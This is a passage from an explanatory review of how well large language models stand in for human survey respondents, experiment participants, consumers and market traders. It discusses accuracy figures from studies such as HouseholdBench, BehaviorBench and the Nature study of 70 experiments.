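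Giving the twins survey answers improved their predictions on nearly every question, but the random forest still predicted individuals better on 11 of the 15. Twins with only demographics almost always gave the correct answer to the interest question, €2,420. Those with survey answers made a few of people's mistakes but did not reproduce their "don't know" answers. Both kinds of twin gave middling answers for people who were very sure or very doubtful that they would live to a given age.

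Accuracy also depends on how the researcher presents the information. When Kinzinger and Hartmann gave models the full amount of information, accuracy was 0.3 to 9.8 percentage points higher with the original questions and answers than with a written summary, depending on the model and settings. One woman, asked how far a statement about getting annoyed applied to her, had chosen the lowest of six points. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed, not her exact position on the scale.

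Summaries do not always reduce accuracy. In Park and colleagues' study, replacing the interviews with bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, and randomly deleting 80% of each interview lowered it by only about two. The Columbia group got similar results from the full answers and from a summary a tenth as long, which kept details such as how a person's personality scores ranked against other people's. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) concludes from such mixed results that how the researcher organises the information matters, as well as how much of it they keep.

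It is hard to choose which of a person's earlier answers to use for a prediction. Kinzinger and Hartmann tried starting with the questions on which people differed most, but these worked no better than questions chosen at random. People can differ sharply on a question that is unrelated to the one the researcher wants to predict. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) therefore proposes learning, for each task, which earlier answers matter and in which direction they should move the prediction.

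### When individual accuracy matters

Filling in missing answers requires good individual predictions, but it is also the task where the alternatives to twins are strongest. When only some respondents skipped a question, a random forest can learn from those who answered it. Even Chen and colleagues' lookup table did at least as well as their LLMs. Twins have a clearer advantage when nobody has answered the question yet.

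In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), a model received a participant's ratings of up to seven health messages and predicted how that person would rate a new one. A health service could use such predictions to send each person the message most likely to help.

A company choosing whom to contact only needs the twins to put people in the right order. Suppose it wants to reach the half of its customers most interested in a product, and interest follows a bell curve. If it picks the half whose twins seem most interested, a correlation of 0.197 means about 56% of those picked belong to the more interested half. Picking at random gives 50%, and twins with the Columbia study's demographic correlation of 0.145 give about 55%. At the German study's correlation of 0.59, it would be 70%, which could be well worth paying for.

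Population estimates do not require individual accuracy, and pursuing it can make the estimates worse. Suppose 70 of 100 people with identical profiles support closing the city centre to cars. Predicting "yes" for everyone gets 70 people right but puts support at 100%. Assigning "yes" to 70 people at random and "no" to the rest gets only about 58 right but puts support at the correct 70%. In the Dutch study, a milder case, personal information brought the overall distributions of answers much closer to the real ones but raised exact matches by only a few points.

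The model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) estimates distributions of answers without twins, interviews or individual training records. On held-back questions from surveys similar to those in its training data, its total variation distance was 4.5 points, compared with 5.6 for using the national figure. On new questions, it did worse than Claude Opus 5.5, which also used no twins (4.7 points against 3.3).

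Rich personal data did not make the Columbia twins good at predicting average answers either. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate is roughly as accurate as asking ten people. Asking a few dozen of the 2,058 participants the new question would have given a better estimate.

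## Predicting the result of an experiment

A survey experiment tests whether a message or a change of wording affects people's answers. The researcher splits participants at random into a treatment group, which sees the message, and a control group, which does not, and asks both groups the same question. The difference between their average answers is the treatment effect. To predict it with an LLM, the researcher has synthetic respondents answer the question with and without the message, then subtracts the average answer without it from the average answer with it.

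Suppose the council wants to know whether a leaflet about air pollution would raise support for closing the city centre to cars. Among real residents, support is 40% without the leaflet and 45% with it. A synthetic sample gives 55% and 60%. Both percentages are 15 points too high, but the 5-point effect is correct. Subtracting one percentage from the other removes any error that both groups share, so a model can predict the result of an experiment well even when its toplines are wrong.

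### A test on 70 experiments

The best-known test began as a working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The final version, led by Ashokkumar, appeared in *Nature* in 2026. It covers 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, which measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants. The original researchers had all preregistered their plans, which makes it harder to report only favourable results. The team gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical Americans along with each experiment's messages and questions, then compared its simulated answers across conditions.

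In the working paper, which used nearly the same experiments, the predicted and real effects correlated at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training text ended, so GPT-4 was probably not just recalling published results. The *Nature* version also found high correlations for unpublished studies and for several open models. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, and Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who was not part of the team, notes that combining the two worked better than either alone.

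The team also tested predictions for 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many treatments at once, with 606 effects in total. The correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. One likely reason is that a correlation across many experiments partly reflects how well a model predicts on which topics people are easy to influence. Suppose three messages about taxes raise support by 1, 2 and 3 points, and three messages about recycling raise it by 11, 12 and 13 points. A model that predicts 3, 2 and 1 for taxes and 13, 12 and 11 for recycling has a correlation of 0.95, even though it ranks the messages on each topic in reverse order. Anyone choosing between messages on one topic should therefore give more weight to the megastudy results than to the correlation of 0.85.

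Predictions were broadly accurate across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. When Pew tested toplines, it found that predictions were less accurate for Republicans. Both results can hold because a model can misjudge how many Republicans hold an opinion and still predict how much a message will change their opinions.

### How a high correlation can hide doubled effects

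GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Correlation does not measure this kind of error, as a made-up example with five versions of the council's leaflet shows. The effects are in percentage points.

| Leaflet | Real effect | Predicted effect | Prediction halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 13 | 6.5 |
| E | 8 | 14 | 7 |
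| Correlation with real effects | | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Average error | | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The predictions correctly identify E as the best leaflet. But they have the same average error, 4 points, as predicting no effect for any leaflet, so they are not useful as estimates of size until someone halves them. Researchers can justify halving them if past experiments have shown that the model predicts effects twice as large as the real ones, but the right factor may be different for a new subject.

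*Forecasting Social Science* analysed 53,298 human forecasts for 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Like LLMs, people overestimated effects on average, although their average forecast was quite predictive. LLMs may also exaggerate effects because a synthetic respondent processes every word of a message, while many real participants skim it.

Newer forecasts seem to have less of this problem. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gathered forecasts of 889 effects from 39 papers whose results were first released in 2026, after the models' training or knowledge cutoffs. The LLMs based their forecasts on the studies' registered plans. The best model had a median error of 0.054 standard deviations and a mean error of 0.093. Unlike the doubled predictions in the leaflet example, the forecasts did substantially better than predicting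 no effect every time. They also beat a forecast that used the average effect from the other papers.

The mean squared error was 0.0218. In the same units, an experiment with n people in each group has an expected squared error of about 2/n, so the forecasts were roughly as accurate as a small experiment with 92 people per group. This comparison slightly understates their accuracy, because the published results also contain sampling error. But many real effects are small, so by this measure even a forecast of zero would be as accurate as an experiment with a fair number of participants. The 889 effects come from only 39 papers, and effects within a paper tend to be similar.

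### Reruns of psychology experiments

Reruns of published psychology experiments have been less successful. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) used GPT-4 in place of the participants in 154 experiments from leading journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which the effect of one thing depends on another (for example, a leaflet that persuades parents but nobody else). Some of the failures may reflect errors in the original studies, since interactions are hard to measure and some published ones are probably not real. A later version of the paper covered 156 experiments and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 as well as GPT-4, all of which are now old models.

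Cui and colleagues also found that GPT-4 overestimated effects and could produce false positives, statistically significant effects where people had shown none. False positives matter as much as the 76%. Suppose a model finds an effect in 76 of 100 experiments where people showed one, and also in 60 of 100 where they showed none. If half of a researcher's ideas work, a positive simulation raises the chance that a given idea works from 50% to only 56%. If the model instead found an effect in 5 of the 100 experiments where people showed none, a positive simulation would raise the chance to 94%.

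Low variation in the answers makes false positives more likely, just as it makes regression estimates look too precise. Suppose a change of wording that makes no difference to people shifts a model's average answer by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, with 200 answers per group. If the standard deviation is a realistic 1.5 points, the shift is 1.3 standard errors and not significant. If it is only 0.8 points, the same shift is 2.5 standard errors and statistically significant.

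*Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* compared GPT-3.5's answers with results from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated well-known psychology studies with large new samples. Six of the studies could not be analysed because nearly all the simulated participants gave the same answer, which the paper calls a "correct answer" effect. This resembles the hyper-accuracy that Aher and colleagues found in 2022.

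Evidence also suggests that LLMs can identify doubtful findings. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) found that simulated samples seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate with people, but did reproduce some of those that had replicated. Small open models did about as well as GPT-4o. One study in the Many Labs 2 comparison fits this pattern. The original researchers found that reading a passage that described a natural event as structured rather than random changed participants' willingness to pursue a goal by 0.49 standard deviations. The effect was −0.02 in the large human replication and 0.06 in GPT-3.5's answers.

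This seems to conflict with the false positives in Cui and colleagues' reruns. A possible explanation is that findings that fail to replicate are often surprising, so a model is less likely to produce them. When people unexpectedly show no effect, the model may still produce the effect most readers would have expected. If so, LLM simulations are more useful for casting doubt on a surprising result than for confirming a plausible one.

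### What the prompt leaves unsaid

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) raises a more basic objection. An experiment is supposed to change one thing and leave everything else the same, but changing one thing in a prompt can also change how the model fills in details the prompt does not mention.

Price is the standard example. Suppose a drinks company wants to know how many people would buy a bottle of cola at $1 and at $3. In a real experiment it sets the price at random, so both groups of customers are in the same mix of shops and have similar incomes. In a simulation it changes only the number in the prompt. But in the text that the model learned from, cola that costs $3 is mostly sold in places like airports, so the higher price also suggests a different shop, a different customer and more expensive alternatives. In symbols, the simulation estimates

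P(buy | price) = Σ P(buy | price, setting) · P(setting | price), summed over all settings.

In a real experiment the last term is P(setting), because random assignment makes the setting independent of the price. The table uses made-up numbers and assumes the model predicts exactly how customers behave in each setting.

| | Buy at $1 | Buy at $3 | Effect of the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket customers | 60% | 20% | −40 points |
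| Airport customers | 90% | 60% | −30 points |
| Real experiment, half of customers in each place | 75% | 40% | −35 points |
| Simulation that assumes 90% supermarket at $1 and 90% airport at $3 | 63% | 56% | −7 points |

The simulation finds only a fifth of the real effect, so the company might conclude that it can triple its price and lose almost no sales. Gui and Toubia argue that better training data would not solve this, because the prompt is ambiguous and the model infers a reasonable setting from it. A higher interest rate in a prompt could similarly suggest a booming economy.

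Researchers can add the missing details to the prompt, for example that the customer is in a supermarket, that the cola usually costs $1 and that a rival brand costs $1.20. If the setting is always a supermarket, the simulation above gives the correct supermarket effect of −40 points. But no list of details is complete, and each detail in the prompt gets more attention than it would in real life. A shopper who would never have checked the rival's price now compares the two brands, so the simulated effect may become too large.

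Gui and Toubia see more promise in telling the model about the experiment itself, for instance that the company picked the price at random from $1, $2 and $3 and changed nothing else. The price is then no evidence that the setting is an airport. But researchers usually don't tell real customers that they are in a price experiment, because people who know what a study is about may behave differently. A simulated customer told about the experiment may give the answers an economics textbook would predict.

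The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict. People in a survey who read only that a cola costs $3 will also make guesses about the shop. If the model makes the same guesses, it can correctly predict the survey's result, even though both results differ from what would happen in a real supermarket. This probably helps explain why GPT-4 did so well on survey experiments. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of research on causal inference, calls the performance of synthetic experiments in more realistic settings "an important open question".

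*The AI interviewer* cites a test in which LLM predictions were about 78% accurate across 276 economics field experiments, which observe what people do in ordinary life. This figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because a forecaster who always predicts that the treatment works as intended will also be right about many published experiments.

### How well current models imitate participants

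*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 12 behavioural science tasks. Several tasks test whether a model can reproduce the answers and choices that make up a simulated experiment, but none requires it to predict a treatment effect. The data include personality questionnaires and records of economic games played by people from more than 50 countries. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, ranked first for predicting individuals, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for matching whole distributions.

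Even the best models predicted individual people's responses poorly. Given a person's demographics, the best model predicted 32.4% of answers to personality questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guesses on a five-point scale. When the model also had all the person's other answers, the best score was 49.0%. In games where choices range from 0 to 100, the best model's predictions of a player's next move were off by 17.7 on average, even after seeing the player's earlier rounds.

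The group results are more relevant for experiments. The table shows some of the models that did best on either ranking, with results averaged over nine tasks.

| Model | Spread of answers (people = 1) | Error of the average (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.93 | 0.38 |

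Opus 5 estimated averages much better than Opus 4.6 did, but its answers were no more varied. Too little variation distorts the predicted effect when researchers divide it by the standard deviation of the answers, as psychologists usually do. If a model predicts the shift in the average correctly but the standard deviation of its answers is only 0.53 of the human one, the standardised effect will be 1.9 times the true one. Researchers can avoid this by dividing the predicted shift by the standard deviation from a real survey that used the same scale.

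Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, gave answers with nearly the right spread but ranked 18th of 20 at predicting individuals. Fine-tuning two other models on a broader mix of behavioural data improved their match with human distributions by 46 to 63% and their individual predictions by 4 to 12%.

### Choosing treatments and planning samples

Predictions are most useful when a researcher has more ideas than money to test them. Suppose the council has 20 draft leaflets whose real effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real effects, the leaflet with the highest prediction will on average beat a randomly chosen one by 1.9 points. The leaflet with the largest real effect would on average beat it by 3.7 points. Testing the five leaflets with the highest predictions on residents would be better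 than relying on the predictions alone. Predictions that double the size of every effect would still work here, because only their order matters.

They do a lot of harm when a researcher uses them to plan a sample. The usual formula for comparing two averages, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, is

people per group ≈ 16 / (effect in standard deviations)².

With support near 50%, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is 50 points, so a 5-point effect is 0.1 standard deviations and requires about 1,600 people per group. If the model predicts a 10-point effect, the formula gives 400 people per group. With that sample, the council would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the real 5-point effect, and would probably conclude that an effective leaflet does not work. Halving the prediction before calculating the sample size would avoid this. Planning for the smallest effect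 that would make the leaflet worth printing is safer still.

The same ability has harmful uses. The *Nature* study tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model that refuses to write such posts may still help someone choose the most effective ones from an existing set.

Simulations cannot replace the final test on people, particularly for a new kind of treatment. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used thousands of tests from the website Upworthy to examine A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of something to randomly chosen users. Only certain methods of adjusting the LLM's predictions with human data recovered the real treatment effect. Those methods assume that predictions will relate to real responses in the same way for the new treatment as for past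 ones. Nobody can check this assumption without running the new test, and it becomes less plausible the more the new treatment differs from earlier ones. A company can therefore rely on a simulation more for its hundredth headline than for a new product, even though it would most like to avoid the cost of testing the new product.

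## Simulating households, consumers and markets

Governments and companies often want to know what people will do with their money, such as how much of a tax rebate they will spend or whether they will buy a new toothpaste. Many households will do roughly the same next month as they did last month, so a model is useful here only if it predicts more accurately than assuming nothing changes.

### Household decisions

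*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) uses six large US surveys to set 32 prediction tasks about spending, income, work, housing and expectations for the economy. The model receives a household's background, its earlier answers and current figures such as inflation, and predicts the household's next answer. Eighteen baseline tasks contain only this information. The other 14, called policy-response tasks, add an event such as a job loss, the 2008 stimulus payments or a hypothetical rise in income.

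The team tested 13 LLMs on up to 200 observations per task and compared them with two simpler methods. The no-change baseline repeats the household's last answer or predicts no response to the event. For the second method, the team trained gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, separately for each task on real answers from other periods.

For numeric answers, the benchmark uses relative error:

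relative error = total error of the model / total error of the no-change baseline

If a household spent $4,000 last quarter and $4,600 this quarter, a baseline that assumes no change misses by $600. A model that predicts $4,300 misses by $300, so its relative error is 0.5. A relative error above 1 means the model did worse than the baseline.

| Method | Relative error, numeric tasks (lower is better) | F1, categories (higher is better) |
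|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.811 | 0.432 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.878 | 0.413 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.905 | 0.406 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.910 | 0.399 |
| No change | 1.000 | 0.315 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.007 | 0.385 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.304 | 0.346 |

If the no-change baseline misses a household's spending by $500 on average, these scores mean Fable 5.1 would miss by about $439 and the trees by about $406. Fable 5.1's gain is modest, but it had no training on the tasks, and the LLMs did about as well on answers released after their knowledge cutoffs. The trees need past answers to the same question, which a government planning a new kind of benefit would not have.

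No model beat the no-change baseline at predicting the probabilities that people state, such as their chance of losing their job. On the baseline tasks of this type, people gave exactly the same answer as before 27% of the time, more often than the models predicted.

On the numeric policy-response tasks, Fable 5.1's error was 13.6% lower than that of a baseline that assumes no response. However, this score does not isolate the effect of the policy. A household that had an unusually expensive quarter before its stimulus payment will probably spend less afterwards anyway. A model that predicts this return to normal can beat the baseline without using the payment information. Comparing the model's predictions with and without the payment in the prompt would be a better test.

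Some of the errors would badly distort a simulated economy. One question asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income people would spend or donate. The median household answered 5%, while Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 astra predicted 30 to 40%. (Total spending depends on the average household, which may spend much more than the median one, so the error in total spending could be smaller than this suggests.)

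The same three models also predicted that 94 to 100% of unemployed workers would still be unemployed a month later, but only half were. If a simulation applied the predicted rates every month, at least 83% of the workers would still be unemployed after three months, compared with about 13% at the real rate. The single-choice format, which exaggerates common answers, probably explains part of the overestimate.

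Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two small open models on about 100,000 answers from the baseline tasks. They then averaged 16 predictions for each numeric answer. The table shows relative errors.

| Model | Baseline tasks | Policy-response tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned, 16 predictions | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 1.04 |
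| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned, 16 predictions | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

With fine-tuning and averaging, a model small enough to run on a good laptop became slightly more accurate than Fable 5.1 on the kinds of task it was trained on. The paper reports that the gains carried over to the policy-response tasks, which were not in the training data. They did for the smaller model, but its error on those tasks was still 13% larger than if it had predicted no response. Neither small model is ready to predict the effects of a new policy.

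Averaging predictions helped the fine-tuned models much more than the original ones, probably because fine-tuning had made their individual predictions more varied, as real answers are. However, a simulated population built from averages would vary too little.

### Expectations about the economy

Expectations affect spending too, since a household that expects higher prices may buy a car now instead of next year. In *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, Lin, Sun and Yan (2025) tried to reproduce three surveys of such expectations. They gave synthetic households real respondents' characteristics and earlier expectations, along with popular posts on the subject from the social network X. They also told each household in the prompt how confident to be in its earlier expectations. Synthetic experts received professional profiles and web search results.

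In the first survey, households and experts predicted how inflation and unemployment would respond to four shocks, such as a $30 rise in the price of oil. In the second, people read a forecast of either 2% or 6% annual growth in house prices, then gave their own expectations. The third was the University of Michigan's 2025 consumer survey, which the team simulated from 2024 data.

Lin and colleagues grouped the real and synthetic answers into ranges, compared the share of answers in each range, and scored the similarity on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The score was about 0.8 in most cases and never below 0.5. The synthetic answers also reproduced a difference between homeowners and renters. Most renters thought rising house prices would make them worse off, while most owners expected to be better off or unaffected. As in most other studies, the synthetic answers were too uniform.

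The Michigan survey was the strictest test, because its 2025 answers came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the synthetic households started from real people's 2024 expectations, and removing earlier expectations was one of the changes that reduced similarity most. The 2024 answers would therefore be the natural baseline. Lin and colleagues mainly compare their method with the same LLM without the extra information, which is a much weaker baseline. HouseholdBench suggests that repeating people's old answers could do about as well as their method. Lin and colleagues recommend the method for pilot studies and as a supplement to surveys, which seems right.

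### Interest in new products

Before launching a product, companies often show people a description and ask how likely they are to buy it, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). When LLMs answer this question with a number, they mostly choose 3. Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, proposed a method called semantic-similarity rating to avoid this. They work for PyMC Labs, a data science consultancy, and the toothpaste maker Colgate-Palmolive, so both employers could benefit if the method succeeds. It has four steps:

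1. The LLM receives a person's profile and a picture of the product idea.
2. It says in a sentence or two how likely it is to buy the product, for example "I'd probably try it if it isn't too expensive."
3. Another model converts this reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each point on the scale.
4. The researcher measures how similar the reply's embedding is to each of the five others, subtracts the lowest similarity from all of them, and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

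In symbols, if s(r) is the similarity to the statement for rating r, the probability of that rating is

p(r) = (s(r) − s_min) / Σ (s(k) − s_min), summed over the five ratings k.

Made-up similarities for the reply above might give these results:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| After subtracting the lowest | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
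| Probability | 0% | 8% | 20% | 40% | 32% |

The reply counts mostly as a 4 or a 5, with an average of about 4.0. The team averaged the probabilities over six sets of reference statements because the results vary slightly with the wording.

The team tested the method on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human participants in total. The table shows the results for GPT-4o. The first measure is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of real and synthetic ratings. The second measures how well the method identified the products that people liked more.

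| Method | Match with the distribution of ratings | "Correlation attainment" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM gives a number | 0.26 | 80% |
| LLM writes a reply, then converts it to a number | 0.72 | 85% |
| Semantic-similarity rating | 0.88 | 90% |

The paper describes the last figure as 90% of "human test–retest reliability". The team estimated this reliability without surveying anyone twice, by splitting each survey's participants into random halves and correlating the products' average ratings in one half with those in the other. It then divided the correlation between synthetic and human averages by this human correlation, so the 90% is not the share of answers that were right. If the two halves correlate at 0.70, for example, a score of 90% means the synthetic averages correlate with the human ones at 0.63.

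The paper treats the correlation between the halves as the highest possible score, but a method can exceed it because both halves contain sampling error, which weakens their correlation. In the example, a method that gave every product's true average rating would correlate with one half at √0.70 = 0.84, for a score of 120%. A correlation of 0.63 is 75% of 0.84.

The good match with the distribution of ratings is also less useful than the correlation to a company choosing between product ideas, because the company needs to know which ones people prefer. When the team removed the demographic profiles from Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompts, the match rose to 0.91, but the score for telling products apart fell from 92% to 50%. People gave nearly all the products an average rating close to 4, so a method can match the distributions by rating every product favourably.

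Semantic-similarity rating beat a reasonable baseline, scoring 88% compared with 65% for gradient-boosted trees trained on half of the surveys and tested on the other half. The trees did worse here than in HouseholdBench, probably because they received only broad features of each product, while the LLM received the whole description. But Maier and colleagues tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on new ones. On a question about the product's relevance, semantic-similarity rating scored 82%, while having the LLM convert its own replies to numbers scored 91%.

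Even a perfect score would only show that the method reproduces what people say they would buy. Survey respondents can say yes without spending anything, but shoppers have limited budgets and must choose among rival products. *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026) uses a more relevant test, comparing synthetic shopping baskets with what real households bought. Its baseline fills the baskets according to past purchase rates, without an LLM.

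Online reviews are another source of data on real customers, but showing LLMs the review text can make the task too easy. In *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), LLMs received the text of real reviews without the star ratings and then rated 120 Amazon products. Their average ratings correlated with the real ones at 0.60, but this mostly tested whether they could convert a written opinion into stars.

### Willingness to pay

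To set a price, a company needs to know how much money a feature is worth to customers. The usual method is conjoint analysis, in which people repeatedly choose between products that differ in price and features. A statistical model then estimates how much each feature, and each extra dollar of price, changes the chance that people choose a product:

willingness to pay = effect of the feature / effect of one dollar off the price

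*Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023) applied this method to LLMs' choices. In an early test with one of OpenAI's GPT models, adding fluoride to toothpaste had an effect of 1.647 on the model's choices, and each dollar off the price had an effect of 0.484, so the fluoride was worth $3.40 (1.647 ÷ 0.484). A survey of real people had put the value at $3.27.

Later tests were less successful. Brand and colleagues surveyed about 300 people for each of five studies and compared their answers with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model.

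| Feature | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoride in toothpaste | $2.60 | $8.20 |
| Pancake-flavoured toothpaste instead of mint | about −$7.00 | above zero |
| One gigabyte of laptop memory, income under $50,000 | $17.80 | −$4.40 |
| One gigabyte of laptop memory, income over $150,000 | $19.40 | $99.60 |

People in the two income groups valued laptop memory almost equally, but the model's answers made the groups look very different. About half the people in each group chose neither laptop. The model chose neither 95% of the time when the prompt described a low-income customer and 34% of the time when it described a high-income one.

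The models also had trouble with new features. GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices implied that a laptop's built-in projector was worth about $1,074, almost three times the human estimate. GPT-4o's estimate of $333 was close to the human one, so some of these errors may be specific to the older model. That is risky to assume, though, because other models had different problems, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet greatly overestimating people's preference for MacBooks.

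Fine-tuning on human choices improved estimates within the same type of product. After training on a survey about ordinary toothpaste, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced a value of −$2.40 for pancake flavour, which would at least stop a company from launching it. Training on ordinary laptops also corrected the estimate for the projector. But training on laptops worsened most estimates for tablets, and adding customers' income and gender to the training data did not produce realistic differences between groups.

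*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) used LLMs to estimate how much money people would want in return for giving up various goods. Its October 2025 abstract called the estimates realistic and comparable to those from human studies, but the April 2026 revision calls them "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" and recommends LLMs only as a supplement to human studies. The paper also found that fine-tuning and information beyond demographics helped, while changing the prompting strategy or temperature made little difference.

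LLMs may also be biased towards high prices. AAPOR's *Can Generative AI Replace Market Research?* describes a test in which six LLMs estimated the best price for a product. In 81% of cases, their estimate was higher than the price derived from a survey of 523 people, often by more than 25%. One possible reason is the problem of unstated assumptions that Gui and Toubia describe, since a high price in a prompt can also suggest a better product or a richer customer.

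### The coffee study

Morris and Leff (2025), in *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, asked 1,519 American adults from Verasight's panel about coffee. They then gave GPT-5 each person's demographics and politics and had it choose one answer to each question. GPT-5's average error was 19.8 points.

| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |
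| Have heard of Starbucks | 91% | 100% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |

The survey also described six invented autumn drinks and asked which one people would most like to buy. Four drinks each got between 18 and 21% of people's votes. GPT-5 gave 66% of its votes to one drink, "Autumn Ember", a pumpkin latte with a toasted marshmallow topping. The single-choice format probably turned a slight preference for this drink into a large majority. When real preferences are this evenly spread, picking the wrong drink may cost a company little, but stocking enough ingredients for 66% of customers to order it would be expensive.

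Morris and Leff then added each person's coffee habits to the profile, such as their weekly budget and how often they bought lattes. This reduced the average error on the invented drinks from 18 to 11 points, a fall of about 39%, although their report gives the fall as 50%. The error on a question about Starbucks' prices fell from 20 to 9 points, but GPT-5 still never answered that they were about the same as other chains'.

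The basic set-up in this test failed badly. Morris and Leff did not try stated probabilities or semantic-similarity rating, so the test does not establish the limits of the method.

### Markets of simulated traders

In a market, people respond to each other as well as to the product, so small errors in simulated individuals can add up to a very different outcome. Economists have studied these interactions in laboratory markets, where human traders often produce bubbles, with the price rising far above what the asset is worth and then crashing.

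In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) repeated one of these experiments with LLMs. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 each period, 0.7 on average, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. Since 14 in cash also earns 0.7 per period, a share is always worth 14.

The team ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 human markets. The table converts the published squared errors into typical distances from the true value of 14.

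| Traders | Typical distance of the price from 14 |
|---|---|
| People (average price over 19 markets) | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |

GPT-3.5, Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced price patterns somewhat like those of people, but with much smaller bubbles. When all six models traded in the same market, one of three runs produced a noticeable bubble. Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use LLM markets to imitate human markets, or even to pilot human experiments.

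Those models are now old, and newer ones behave less uniformly. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 LLMs in a different experiment, in which six participants repeatedly predict the price of an asset and earn more for accurate predictions. Their average prediction determines the price:

price = (average prediction + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone predicts 60, the price is 60, which is what the asset is worth. But if everyone predicts 100, the price is 98, so their prediction is nearly correct even though it is far above what the asset is worth. Participants know the dividend and the interest rate but not the formula.

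Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods. This happened in five of six human markets. Among the LLMs, five produced bubbles, three kept the price at or near 60, and seven did neither. The table shows some of these LLMs, each in markets with six copies of the same model.

| Traders | Markets with a bubble | Average overpricing | Periods from start to peak | Periods until the price halves |
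|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83% | 240% | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 325% | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 212% | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| o3 | 100% | 142% | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 1% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Qwen3-14B matched human traders more closely than standard economic theory did, although its bubbles grew faster and took longer to burst. With its reasoning turned off, it produced no bubbles. The paper suggests that bubbles form only when a model can extrapolate a trend but cannot work out that the asset is worth 60. If so, more capable models may be worse substitutes for human traders. A researcher could also get either a bubble or a stable market by choosing a different model, so a match with one human experiment is weak evidence about how people would behave under new market rules.

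Mixing models made the results less predictable. About half of 50 runs with six different models produced a bubble, although only two of the six formed bubbles among copies of themselves. In another test, one Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. It first predicted 60, then began to anticipate the others' predictions and follow the trend. This earned it more than the Qwen traders but made the price swing more widely. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but it earned less and made the price swings smaller.

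## Asking about the present: outdated knowledge and leaked answers

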